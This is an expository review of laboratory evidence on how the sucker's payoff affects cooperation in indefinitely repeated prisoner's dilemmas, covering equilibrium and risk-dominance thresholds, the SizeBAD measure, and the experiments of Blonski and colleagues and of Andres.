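# How the sucker's payoff affects cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas: the laboratory evidence

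## The game, its four payoffs and how repetition is produced in the laboratory

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game one hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story of two prisoners and a prosecutor to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

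When the same two players meet repeatedly without knowing which meeting will be the last, cooperation can be worthwhile, because a player who defects now may lose the partner's cooperation later. The usual test of whether cooperation can be worthwhile uses three of the game's four payoffs. It omits the sucker's payoff, which a player earns by cooperating while the other defects, but people in laboratory experiments still respond to it.

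The table below shows payoffs from one such experiment, Andres (2023), *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Students at the University of Potsdam played one of two versions of the game, which differ only in the sucker's payoff. The entries are the points the player choosing the row earns in one round.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 90 (reward) | S = 70 or 0 (sucker's payoff) |
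| **Player defects** | T = 100 (temptation) | P = 80 (punishment) |

A table of this shape is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. If R were above T, a player facing a cooperator would do best to cooperate. If S were above P, a player facing a defector would do best to cooperate, as in the game of chicken. If P were above R, both players would earn more from mutual defection than from mutual cooperation, so there would be no dilemma.

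Most authors add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which rules out games where two players could earn more by taking turns defecting while the other cooperates than by always cooperating. In the table above, taking turns earns each player an average of 85 points a round when S = 70 and 50 points when S = 0. Steady cooperation earns 90, so both versions meet the condition. Some experimenters break it on purpose. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, used one table with T = 48, R = 24, P = 20 and S = 12, where taking turns earns each player an average of 30 points a round and mutual cooperation earns 24.

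Changing S alone also changes whether taking turns is better than always defecting. At S = 70, two players who take turns defecting earn more than two who always defect (85 against 80). At S = 0, they earn much less (50 against 80). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the dividing line as a separate condition, P ≤ ½(T + S), which hardly anyone includes in the definition of the game. S also changes how much a lone cooperator gives up. Cooperating with a defector raises the defector's earnings by 20 points in both versions, but it lowers the cooperator's own by 10 points at S = 70 and by 80 at S = 0.

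### Gain and loss

Experimenters use different currencies and different scales, so comparisons need a common unit. The usual one is R − P, the amount by which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. Subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by R − P turns mutual cooperation into 1 and mutual defection into 0, and leaves two numbers to describe the game:

- the gain, g = (T − R)/(R − P), is the extra earned by defecting on a cooperator;
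- the loss, ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P), is what a player forgoes by cooperating with a defector.

On this scale the temptation payoff is 1 + g and the sucker's payoff is −ℓ. In the table above, g = (100 − 90)/(90 − 80) = 1 in both versions, while ℓ is (80 − 70)/10 = 1 when S = 70 and (80 − 0)/10 = 8 when S = 0, so a lower sucker's payoff means a higher ℓ. The condition against turn-taking becomes g < 1 + ℓ, which holds in any game with g of 1 or less.

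Under standard assumptions about utility, rescaling payoffs in this way should not change behaviour. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) tested this in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey that pools data from 15 earlier papers. They regressed first-round cooperation on g, ℓ and the probability of continuation, and added as explanatory variables the constants they had used to shift and divide each experiment's payoffs. The constants had no statistically significant effect. Scale could still have a small influence, but the result gives no reason to distrust g and ℓ as a summary of the payoffs.

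The formulas also show why experiments that vary payoffs seldom isolate the effect of the sucker's payoff. S appears only in ℓ and T only in g, but R and P appear in both, so changing either one changes both ℓ and g. The next table starts from the version with S = 70 and changes one payoff at a time.

| Change | g | ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| None (T = 100, R = 90, P = 80, S = 70) | 1 | 1 |
| S falls to 0 | 1 | 8 |
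| T rises to 105 | 1.5 | 1 |
| R rises to 95 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| P rises to 85 | 2 | 3 |

Raising the reward lowers both the gain and the loss, and raising the punishment payoff increases both. If cooperation then changes, the experimenter cannot tell whether the gain or the loss is responsible. Much of the best-known evidence comes from experiments that changed both. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, kept T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 throughout and set R at 32, 40 or 48. Although S was constant, the loss ℓ fell from 1.86 to 0.87 to 0.57 as R rose, and the gain g fell from 2.57 to 0.67 to 0.09. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared two payoff tables with S = 10 and T = 100 in both. R and P were each ten points higher in the second table, which raised the loss from 0.83 to 1.17 and lowered the gain from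 1.17 to 0.83.

The survey lists 32 combinations of continuation probability, g and ℓ. Only one of its 15 papers, by Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2011), has a pair of treatments with the same continuation probability and g but different ℓ. That pair has g = 1 and ℓ = 1 or 8, the same normalised game as in the table at the head of this section, and Andres modelled his design on theirs. Other such pairs combine treatments from different papers, so the laboratory, instructions and subjects differ too.

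### Repetition without a known last round

A laboratory session has to end, but if both players know which round is last, theory predicts that they will defect in it because there are no later rounds to affect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the standard remedy in 1978. After every round, a random draw determines whether the same pair plays another. The players know the probability that they will, which is called the continuation probability, δ. Dal Bó had one subject roll a four-sided die in front of the others, while later experimenters mostly use a computer.

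The game reaches its second round with probability δ, its third with probability δ², and round t with probability δ^(t−1). Adding these up gives the expected number of rounds:

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.75, the value in Andres's experiment, the expected length is four rounds, but one game in four stops after a single round and about 13 percent last longer than seven. At the end of each round, the expected number of further rounds is always three, so players never get closer to a foreseeable end.

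A game that is sure to stop can stand in for one that goes on forever because the same sum gives a player's total payoff in both. A payoff in round t counts only if the game gets that far, so a player who cares about expected earnings gives it the weight δ^(t−1). A player in an endless game who discounts payoffs by a factor δ per round gives it the same weight. John Nash pointed out this equivalence in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. Experimenters therefore use "infinitely repeated" and "indefinitely repeated" more or less interchangeably.

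Dal Bó tested whether subjects understood the odds of continuation by asking them for the expected length of a game. For δ = 0.5, 71 percent gave the exact answer, and for δ = 0.75, 56 percent did. The average guesses were 1.96 and 3.81 rounds, against true values of 2 and 4. Reinhard Selten and colleagues raised a different objection, that nobody can believe in a constant chance of continuation when the session must end at some point. Dal Bó and Fréchette concede in their survey that subjects may hold their own view of δ, so they trust comparisons between treatments more than predictions that need its exact value. Comparing two sucker's payoffs at the same δ is safer in this respect, because doubts about the end of the session should be similar in both treatments.

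Experimenters can also produce repetition by having subjects play a fixed number of rounds with shrinking payoffs before the random draws begin, or play in blocks and learn only at the end of a block whether the game had already stopped. Fréchette and Yuksel compared the standard method with three alternatives at δ = 0.75 and found the most cooperation under the standard one. Cooperation levels from experiments that use different methods are therefore not strictly comparable.

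### Many supergames, new partners

A supergame, which some authors call a match, is one whole repeated game with the same partner. In the early experiments each subject played just one supergame under each set of conditions. Roth and Murnighan found that first-round cooperation rose from 19 to only 36 percent as δ increased from 0.105 to 0.895. *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Murnighan and Roth, 1983) tested twelve payoff tables with the same continuation probabilities, and cooperation did not rise steadily with δ. It was 18 percent at the lowest δ, 37 percent at 0.5 and 29 percent at the highest.

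Dal Bó points out other weaknesses in these experiments: the subjects played against the experimenter, who followed a set strategy, and their pay was not proportional to their points. But lack of experience seems to account for much of the weak response. Dal Bó and Fréchette used their pooled data to predict what Roth and Murnighan would have seen with experienced subjects. For the same payoffs and the same increase in δ, the predicted rate of first-round cooperation rises from 49 to 62 percent in a subject's first supergame, from 30 to 69 percent in the seventh, and from 20 to 81 percent in the fifteenth. These are fitted values, and those for the fifteenth supergame rest on fewer than half of the subjects, but the effect of δ clearly grows with experience. People need several supergames to learn the incentives and how others respond to them.

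A session now usually consists of several supergames in sequence, each with a different partner and a random length (Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer, 2022, *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*). The number of supergames varies widely. Subjects in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment played between 23 and 77. Andres chose five for his experiment because Blonski and colleagues had reported stable behaviour by the third.

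Changing partners keeps the supergames separate. If the same two people met again, a defection in one supergame could bring retaliation in the next, and the true continuation probability would be higher than the announced one. Random rematching allows the most supergames but lets some pairs meet twice. Perfect-stranger matching prevents this. Andres used it in groups of six, in which each subject met each of the other five once. Dal Bó arranged the pairs so that one subject's choices could not affect any future partner, even through third parties. This arrangement allows fewer supergames. In the pooled data, the choice among these three procedures has no detectable effect on first-round cooperation.

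### Three strategies and two cooperation rates

A strategy specifies what a player does in the first round and after every possible history of play. Three strategies recur throughout the experimental literature.

- **Always Defect**: defect in every round.
- **Grim**: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for good.
- **Tit-for-tat**: cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move.

Against a partner who always defects, a player using either Grim or tit-for-tat cooperates once, earns S, and then defects for the rest of the supergame. With the payoffs in the table at the start of this section, that player earns 10 points less than by defecting from the start when S = 70, and 80 points less when S = 0. Someone who cooperated unconditionally would earn S in every round. Grim and tit-for-tat lead to different moves only when a partner mixes cooperation and defection. A Grim player can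 earn S at most once in a supergame, but a tit-for-tat player cooperates again after the partner does and may then earn S again.

Studies report two cooperation rates, partly because researchers can observe subjects' choices but must infer their strategies. The first-round rate is the share of subjects who cooperate in round one of a supergame. The all-round rate is the share of cooperative choices across all rounds. The first choice is the clearest sign of what a subject intended, because the new partner has not yet done anything, and Andres treats it as a proxy for the choice of strategy. Later choices partly respond to the partner's behavior, and longer supergames contribute more of them.

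Suppose that half the subjects play Grim, half play Always Defect, and pairs form at random. In round one, 50 percent cooperate. From round two on, only Grim players paired with each other still cooperate. They make up a quarter of all pairs, so the rate drops to 25 percent. With δ = 0.75, the expected rate over all rounds is about 31 percent. Cooperation declines in a similar way in real data. In Dal Bó's sessions at that δ, cooperation among subjects with some practice fell from 46 percent in round one to 35 percent in round four.

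Cooperation rates in first rounds and in all rounds can lead to different conclusions. In the first supergame of their 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that first-round cooperation was significantly higher where theory allows cooperation than where it does not (p = 0.023), but the difference across all rounds was not significant (p = 0.151).

The all-round cooperation rate also doesn't show by itself whether cooperation, once begun, is harder to sustain. If the share of Grim players in the example falls from 50 to 30 percent and nobody changes what they do after round one, cooperation in later rounds falls from 25 to 9 percent. This is a steeper proportional drop than in the first round, even though pairs that start by cooperating continue just as before. To measure persistence, an experimenter has to follow the pairs in which both players cooperated at the start and count how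 many continue.

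## What theory predicts when the sucker's payoff changes

In both versions of Andres's game (T = 100, R = 90, P = 80, and S = 70 or 0), mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium at a continuation probability of 0.75, which exceeds the required minimum by the same margin in each. If a player has any doubt about what the partner will do, the two versions no longer give the same incentive to cooperate.

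### The equilibrium threshold

The standard test supposes that the partner plays Grim. A player who also plays Grim earns R in every round, which comes to R/(1 − δ) in expectation. A player who defects in round one earns T once and then P for the rest of the supergame, because the partner never cooperates again. Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

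δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = g/(1 + g).

In Andres's game, cooperation earns an expected 360 points and defection 340, and the threshold is 10/20 = 0.5. Waiting until a later round to defect gives the same comparison, since the expected number of further rounds never changes. Dal Bó and Fréchette explain that the test uses Grim because no other strategy punishes a defection more severely. If steady cooperation earns less than defection against Grim, it also earns less against any partner who would punish less severely.

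The sucker's payoff is missing because a Grim player never defects first. Someone facing Grim can earn S only by defecting, setting off the punishment, and then cooperating while the partner defects, which is a mistake for any S below P. The argument therefore requires S to be below P, which makes permanent defection a credible threat, but it doesn't depend on how far below. Spagnolo and Blonski (2003), in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, point out that economists model cartels and informal contracts the same way, so what a firm earns when its partner cheats doesn't matter in those models either.

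An experimenter can come close to this certainty by having subjects play the repeated game against robots, as *Facing the Grim Truth* did. Against a robot known to play Grim, a change in S should make no difference to a player who wants to earn as much as possible.

### A partner who may always defect

A player with a human partner has no such guarantee. Suppose the player must choose between Grim and Always Defect, and thinks the partner plays Grim with probability p and Always Defect with probability 1 − p. At δ = 0.75 a supergame lasts four rounds on average, so the player's expected total payoffs are as follows:

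| | Partner plays Grim | Partner plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Grim** | 4 × 90 = 360 | S + 3 × 80 = S + 240 |
| **Player plays Always Defect** | 100 + 3 × 80 = 340 | 4 × 80 = 320 |

Compared with Always Defect, Grim earns 20 points more if the partner also plays Grim and 80 − S points less if the partner always defects. A player who cares only about expected points should play Grim if

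20p ≥ (80 − S)(1 − p).

Cooperation is therefore the better choice if p is at least 1/3 when S = 70, and at least 0.8 when S = 0. Someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance of meeting a Grim player should cooperate when S = 70 and defect when S = 0.

The same comparison works for any prisoner's dilemma. In units of R − P, meeting a Grim player makes cooperation worth δ/(1 − δ) − g more than defection: one unit for each expected future round, less the gain from defecting now. Meeting a player who always defects makes it worth ℓ less. Cooperation pays if

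p × [δ/(1 − δ) − g] ≥ (1 − p) × ℓ.

Solving for the p at which the two sides are equal gives the size of the basin of attraction of Always Defect, or SizeBAD:

SizeBAD = (1 − δ)ℓ / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)).

The "basin" is the range of beliefs, starting from p = 0, for which Always Defect is better. With g = 1 and δ = 0.75, the formula gives 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 for ℓ = 1 and 2/2.5 = 0.8 for ℓ = 8, as before. If δ is below the equilibrium threshold, Always Defect is better whatever the player believes, and Dal Bó and Fréchette set SizeBAD to 1.

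SizeBAD is the level of confidence a player needs to cooperate. It does not predict what share of people will cooperate, because that depends on how many are that confident. If beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two-thirds of players would cooperate at S = 70 and one-fifth at S = 0. If everyone put p at 0.9, everyone would cooperate in both versions, and changing the sucker's payoff would appear to have no effect.

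The size of the effect also depends on δ. At δ = 0.55, where cooperation is barely worthwhile even with a partner who is certain to play Grim, lowering S from 70 to 0 raises SizeBAD from 0.82 to 0.97. At δ = 0.95, future cooperation is worth so much that SizeBAD rises only from 0.05 to 0.31. The increase at δ = 0.75, from 0.33 to 0.80, is close to the largest possible for these payoffs. Andres's experiment therefore tests the sucker's payoff under nearly the best conditions for finding an effect, and the same change in S should have a smaller effect in much shorter or longer games.

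With only these two types of partner, the sucker's payoff should affect whether cooperation starts but not whether it continues. Grim cooperates in round one and Always Defect doesn't, so a partner who cooperates in round one must be playing Grim. After that, p is 1 and S drops out of the calculation. If a lower S also makes established cooperation break down more often, the model is missing something, such as partners who cooperate at first and plan to defect later.

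### The risk-dominance threshold

SizeBAD leaves p open. To get a threshold for δ instead, one has to fix the belief, and the usual choice is one half. It comes from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of how players select among several equilibria. In a symmetric game with two strategies, a strategy is risk dominant if it is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Putting p = 1/2 into the condition above leaves δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g + ℓ, or

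δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ) = (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

The next table shows how the three measures change as S falls in Andres's game. He used only the first and last values of S.

| S | ℓ | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | SizeBAD at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

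At δ = 0.75 cooperation is risk dominant when S is 60 or more. This holds in only one of the two versions, although both are well above the equilibrium threshold. The first few points taken off S also raise SizeBAD more than later ones do. Cutting S from 70 to 60 raises SizeBAD by 0.17, while cutting S from 40 to 0 raises it by 0.13.

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo measure how much a game favours cooperation by the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold. This index and SizeBAD always match on whether cooperation is risk dominant, because SizeBAD equals one half exactly when δ is at the threshold, but they can rank two games differently. The version with S = 70 at δ = 0.75 is 0.083 above its threshold and the version with S = 0 at δ = 0.95 is 0.05 above, so the index ranks the first as more favourable. SizeBAD ranks the second as more favourable, for which it is lower (0.31 against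 0.33). Dal Bó and Fréchette prefer SizeBAD because they see no clear reason to measure the distance along δ rather than along g or ℓ.

A threshold can be worked out for beliefs other than one half too. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, does this for any p, and his condition is equivalent to

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g + ℓ(1 − p)/p.

At p = 1 the last term is zero, and the threshold equals the equilibrium threshold. At p = 0.9, a one-in-ten chance of meeting a defector, the threshold is already lower for S = 70 (0.53) than for S = 0 (0.65). The gap is wider at p = 0.5 (0.67 and 0.90) and narrower again at p = 0.2 (0.83 and 0.97). The sucker's payoff therefore has the most influence on players who are unsure whether their partner will cooperate, and little on those who are nearly certain either way.

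### The riskiness of cooperation

Risk dominance can also be defined without beliefs, using what a player loses by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. If both players use Grim, one who switches to Always Defect loses 360 − 340 = 20 points. If both always defect, one who switches to Grim loses 80 − S. Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses at each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. At S = 70 the products are 400 for cooperation and 100 for defection, so cooperation is risk dominant. At S = 0 the product for cooperation is still 400, but the product for defection is 6,400, so defection is risk dominant.

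Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, use this kind of comparison to measure how risky cooperation is. They compare a cooperative equilibrium with permanent mutual defection, which they call uniquely safe. Their measure of riskiness is zero exactly at the risk-dominance threshold. In their textbook illustration, two cooperators earn 9 each and two defectors earn 7 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 8 and the cooperator earns nothing. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and pays more, but defection is risk dominant. A player who deviates alone loses 1 from mutual cooperation and 7 from mutual defection, so the products of the two players' losses are 1 for cooperation and 49 for defection.

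Harsanyi and Selten's full theory would not give this result. In their 1988 book, the equilibrium with higher payoffs takes priority over the risk-dominant one when the two conflict. Cooperation pays both players more than mutual defection, so the theory would select it wherever it is an equilibrium, and S would again be irrelevant. Harsanyi reversed the priority in 1995. The theory is also technically difficult to apply to infinitely repeated games. For games with more than two strategies, its method starts from rough initial beliefs and adjusts them along a continuous path until the players settle on one equilibrium. With infinite repetition, that path may not be unique or even exist, so Blonski and Spagnolo keep the initial beliefs and drop the adjustment.

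Those initial beliefs justify the fifty-fifty rule better than a guess that the partner tosses a coin. A player who has no idea what the partner believes treats every possible belief as equally likely. At S = 70, the partner will cooperate if they think the player will cooperate with a probability of at least 1/3, and the chance that they think so is 2/3. The player also needs a probability of only 1/3, so cooperation is the better choice. At S = 0, the partner will cooperate with probability 0.2, but the player needs 0.8, so defection is better. A lower sucker's payoff therefore discourages cooperation by raising the confidence a player needs and lowering the confidence a player can reasonably have.

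### The axioms

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reach the same threshold from a list of properties that any rule for predicting cooperation should have. They do not start from strategies or beliefs. Breitmoser (2012), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, sets out their five axioms, which in plain terms are these:

1. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the prediction.
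2. For given payoffs there is a critical δ, and cooperation is likely above it and not below.
3. As S falls without limit, the critical δ approaches 1. As S rises towards P, it approaches the equilibrium threshold.
4. The prediction depends on three differences, R − P, T − R and P − S, whose separate effects add up.
5. T − R and P − S have equal weight, so exchanging their sizes leaves the prediction unchanged.

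If the effects add up as a weighted sum, the threshold follows from the axioms. By the first axiom, payoffs can be measured in units of R − P, which leaves two parameters, g and ℓ. Because these have equal weight, cooperation is likely if g + ℓ is no larger than some number that depends only on δ. By the third axiom, the rule must match the equilibrium condition, g ≤ δ/(1 − δ), when ℓ is close to zero, so that number is δ/(1 − δ). The resulting rule, g + ℓ ≤ δ/(1 − δ), is the condition for risk dominance.

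Under the third axiom, the critical δ approaches 1 as S falls, so it must depend on the sucker's payoff. The fifth axiom determines how strongly it does. Breitmoser notes that the equilibrium threshold for Grim satisfies the fourth axiom but fails the fifth, because it gives P − S no weight.

Breitmoser also identifies a strategy, Semi-Grim, for which this threshold is the equilibrium condition when both players use it. The axioms do not provide such a strategy. Under Semi-Grim, players usually cooperate after mutual cooperation and usually defect after mutual defection. If exactly one player cooperated in the last round, both cooperate with the same intermediate probability, regardless of which one cooperated. Players who randomise in this way will sometimes cooperate alone, so S affects their earnings even when both follow the equilibrium.

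In the version of Semi-Grim that matches the threshold, players must be indifferent between cooperating and defecting at every point. Breitmoser's equations then imply that the probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation exceeds the probability after mutual defection by the risk-dominance threshold divided by δ. For Andres's payoffs at δ = 0.75, this difference is 0.67/0.75 = 0.89 when S = 70, which is possible. When S = 0, it would have to be 0.90/0.75 = 1.2, so the equilibrium does not exist, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. In *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, a revision of the earlier paper, Breitmoser (2013) adds that the equilibrium is robust to small random disturbances in players' payoffs and to players forgetting the last round.

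Under Semi-Grim, the sucker's payoff S can affect behaviour throughout a supergame, because a partner may defect at any time, even after both players cooperate in the first round. In the comparison of Grim with Always Defect, a player risks cooperating alone only in the first round.

### How much depends on the assumptions

All the calculations with p allow for only two kinds of partner, although a repeated game has infinitely many strategies. Some of the omissions are harmless. Tit-for-tat earns the same as Grim against Grim, tit-for-tat and Always Defect, so p can stand for the combined share of Grim and tit-for-tat players without changing the totals. (The condition for tit-for-tat to be an equilibrium does contain S, however.) Blonski and Spagnolo defend choosing Grim because no cooperative strategy does better against Always Defect, and all of them earn the same against a cooperative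 partner. Andres adds the empirical defence that most subjects in earlier experiments with δ of 0.75 or less chose Grim or Always Defect.

More forgiving strategies do raise the p that cooperation requires. Suppose the cooperative type responds to a defection with three rounds of defection and then cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime. Two such players can sustain cooperation in equilibrium at δ = 0.75. But against Always Defect, this player earns S again every fourth round, and the defector gains from exploiting the player each time. Cooperation now requires a p of at least 0.58 when S = 70 (0.33 with Grim) and 0.92 when S = 0 (0.80 with Grim). Forgiving a partner who may be a defector makes cooperation riskier, which fits Blonski and Spagnolo's prediction that players can be more forgiving the less risky cooperation is. SizeBAD, calculated with Grim, is therefore a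 lower bound on the confidence that a forgiving player needs.

Strategies other than Grim may reduce the risk. *Robustness to incomplete information in repeated games* (Chassang and Takahashi, 2011) shows that incomplete information affects which strategies are best suited to sustaining cooperation. After a defection, Grim punishes the cheated player as well as the defector. Other strategies punish only the defector, who has to cooperate for a while as the other player defects, so the cheated player recovers some of the loss. These strategies can sustain cooperation in some games where Grim is too fragile, but they are harder to coordinate on without talking.

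The fifty-fifty belief is easier to defend for a first supergame than for a twentieth. Treating all beliefs as equally likely makes sense for someone who knows nothing about the other players, but subjects who have met many partners have evidence about how often people cooperate. If most partners cooperated, p should rise and the sucker's payoff should matter less. If most defected, p could fall so low that cooperation is not worthwhile at either value of S.

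Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, arrive at the same condition without assuming an even chance. In their model, two armed groups decide in each period whether to stay at peace or attack, and any attack starts a war that ends the game. Neither group knows the exact benefit of peace, but each receives a private, slightly inaccurate signal of it and stays peaceful if the signal is above a cutoff. A group whose signal is right at the cutoff has almost no basis for judging whether the other group's signal is above or below it, so it faces close to an even chance of attack. That group's choice determines where the cutoff can lie.

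For equally armed groups, peace survives if a group would lose more by attacking a peaceful neighbour than by staying peaceful when attacked. With the expected totals from Andres's game, this means 360 − 340 > 320 − (S + 240), so S must be above 60, the same threshold as before. The same condition applies even as the errors in the signals shrink to zero and the groups almost never misjudge each other. The loss from being attacked still determines whether peace is possible, although hardly any group suffers it. Extra weapons can therefore endanger peace in the model, because they make being attacked worse as well as making attacking less attractive.

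In the model, a little private information can replace the fifty-fifty belief. It is less clear whether the model describes laboratory experiments, since both players see the same payoff table. The private information would have to concern something the table leaves out, such as how much a player values cooperation apart from the points.

Giving T − R and P − S equal weight is equivalent to assuming the fifty-fifty belief. Suppose the loss counts w times as much as the gain, so that cooperation is likely if g + wℓ ≤ δ/(1 − δ). This is Andres's condition for a general belief p, with w = (1 − p)/p. Equal weight implies p = 1/2. If the loss has only half the weight of the gain, p = 2/3 and the thresholds for δ are 0.60 when S = 70 and 0.83 when S = 0. The logic of the game does not require w to equal 1, but experimenters can estimate w by comparing how strongly cooperation responds to g and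 to ℓ. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, the estimated response to ℓ is somewhat weaker than the response to g, as one would expect if subjects thought their partners slightly more likely to cooperate than not.

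## Experiments that change only the sucker's payoff

Two laboratory experiments compare indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas that differ only in the sucker's payoff. Blonski and colleagues ran the first to test the threshold they had derived from their axioms, and Andres repeated its central comparison in Potsdam in 2022. In each, first-round cooperation was about 30 percentage points lower in the game with the lower sucker's payoff. But both experiments have few independent observations and use the same two values of ℓ, one of them extreme.

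### The 2011 experiment

Blonski and colleagues combined six pairs of g and ℓ with three continuation probabilities to make ten games. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that 200 subjects took part in ten sessions. Subjects played their first game for 11 supergames, or for 8 at the highest δ, where supergames last longer. The design was within-subject, and most subjects then played a different game, so the numbers of subjects per game add up to 380.

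Breitmoser estimated the cooperation rates in the next table by reanalysing the raw data from only the later supergames, when most learning was over. His regression allows for lasting differences between subjects, so the estimates may differ slightly from the plain share of cooperative choices.

| δ | g | ℓ | Subjects | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | First-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
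| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.80 | almost none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 22% |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 40 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 55% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 35% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 24% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 40 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 15% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 8 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 4% |
| 0.875 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 39% |
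| 0.875 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 40 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 37% |

Two of the games have δ = 0.75 and g = 1 and differ only in the loss, ℓ. In normalised form, these are the games with S = 70 and S = 0 that Andres later used. First-round cooperation was 35 percent when ℓ was 1 and 4 percent when it was 8. The equilibrium threshold is the same in both games, so it does not explain the difference. SizeBAD rises from 0.33 to 0.80, which is consistent with the drop in cooperation.

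Forty subjects played each of these two games, half of them as their first game and half after another one. Subjects in the same session learn from overlapping sets of partners, so 40 subjects provide far fewer than 40 independent observations. Another pair of games in the table suggests how much rates can vary by chance. At δ = 0.75, the games with (g, ℓ) = (1, 1) and (0.75, 1.25) have the same risk-dominance threshold and almost the same SizeBAD (0.33 and 0.36), yet cooperation was 35 percent in one and 55 percent in the other. Since such similar games can differ by 20 points, a gap of 31 points is good but not overwhelming evidence. The evidence is stronger because 4 percent is the lowest rate of any game at that δ.

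### Games that the two thresholds rank in opposite orders

The other comparisons change both the gain and the loss. Some still provide evidence about the sucker's payoff, because the equilibrium threshold favours cooperation in one game and the risk-dominance threshold favours it in the other.

One game has (g, ℓ) = (0.5, 3.5) and another has (0.83, 0.5). With R = 90 and P = 80, the first would have T = 95 and S = 45, and the second would have T = 98 and S = 75. The first game has a lower equilibrium threshold (0.33 against 0.45) because the gain from defecting on a cooperator, g, is smaller. The second has a lower risk-dominance threshold (0.57 against 0.80) because the loss from cooperating with a defector, ℓ, is much smaller. At δ = 0.75, cooperation was 15 percent in the first game and 60 percent in the second.

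The second game had both a higher gain and a smaller loss, which should have opposite effects on cooperation. The higher gain gives players more reason to defect, so on its own it should have lowered cooperation. Cooperation was instead 45 points higher in the second game, so, chance aside, the smaller loss alone would have raised it by more than 45 points.

Four more pairs at δ = 0.75 have the same property:

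| Lower equilibrium threshold (g, ℓ) | Cooperation | Lower risk-dominance threshold (g, ℓ) | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 3.5) | 15% | (0.83, 0.5) | 60% |
| (0.5, 3.5) | 15% | (0.75, 1.25) | 55% |
| (0.5, 3.5) | 15% | (1, 1) | 35% |
| (1, 8) | 4% | (2, 2) | 24% |
| (0.75, 1.25) | 55% | (0.83, 0.5) | 60% |

In all five pairs, more subjects cooperated in the game with the lower risk-dominance threshold. Blonski and colleagues also conclude from their own analysis that where the two thresholds predict different changes, cooperation changes as theirs predicts. However, the five pairs are not independent tests, because they come from only six games and three of the pairs include the game (0.5, 3.5). The difference in the last row is also too small to mean much.

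The results from all ten games are further evidence against the equilibrium threshold as a predictor of cooperation. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in every game except (2, 2) at δ = 0.5. Yet 22 percent of subjects cooperated in that game, more than in three of the others where the loss is large: (0.5, 3.5) at δ = 0.5 and at 0.75, and (1, 8). Risk dominance is much better at separating games with high cooperation from games with low cooperation. Cooperation was between 35 and 60 percent in the five games where it is risk dominant, and at most 24 percent in the other five. But it exceeded 50 percent in only two games, so risk dominance does not guarantee that most people will cooperate.

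The data provide weaker evidence for the fifth axiom's assumption that the loss matters as much as the gain, which implies that games with the same g + ℓ have the same cooperation rate. In (2, 2) and (0.5, 3.5), the sum is 4. Cooperation was lower in (0.5, 3.5), the game with the larger loss, at all three values of δ, although the difference was only two points at 0.875. This suggests that the loss counts for more. In (1, 1) and (0.75, 1.25), the sum is 2, and cooperation was higher in the game with the larger loss, which suggests the opposite, so no single weight fits both pairs. Equal weight is a reasonable compromise, but ten games with 20 to 60 subjects each cannot establish it.

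### Filtering and carry-over

Cooperation in these data can be measured by first-round choices or, as Breitmoser notes Blonski and colleagues did, by whether it occurred at least once in any round. A measure of the second kind gives higher rates because a pair counts even if only one player cooperates. With random pairing, individual first-round rates of 35 and 4 percent mean that at least one player cooperates in about 58 and 9 percent of pairs, so the same choices produce a gap of 49 points instead of 31.

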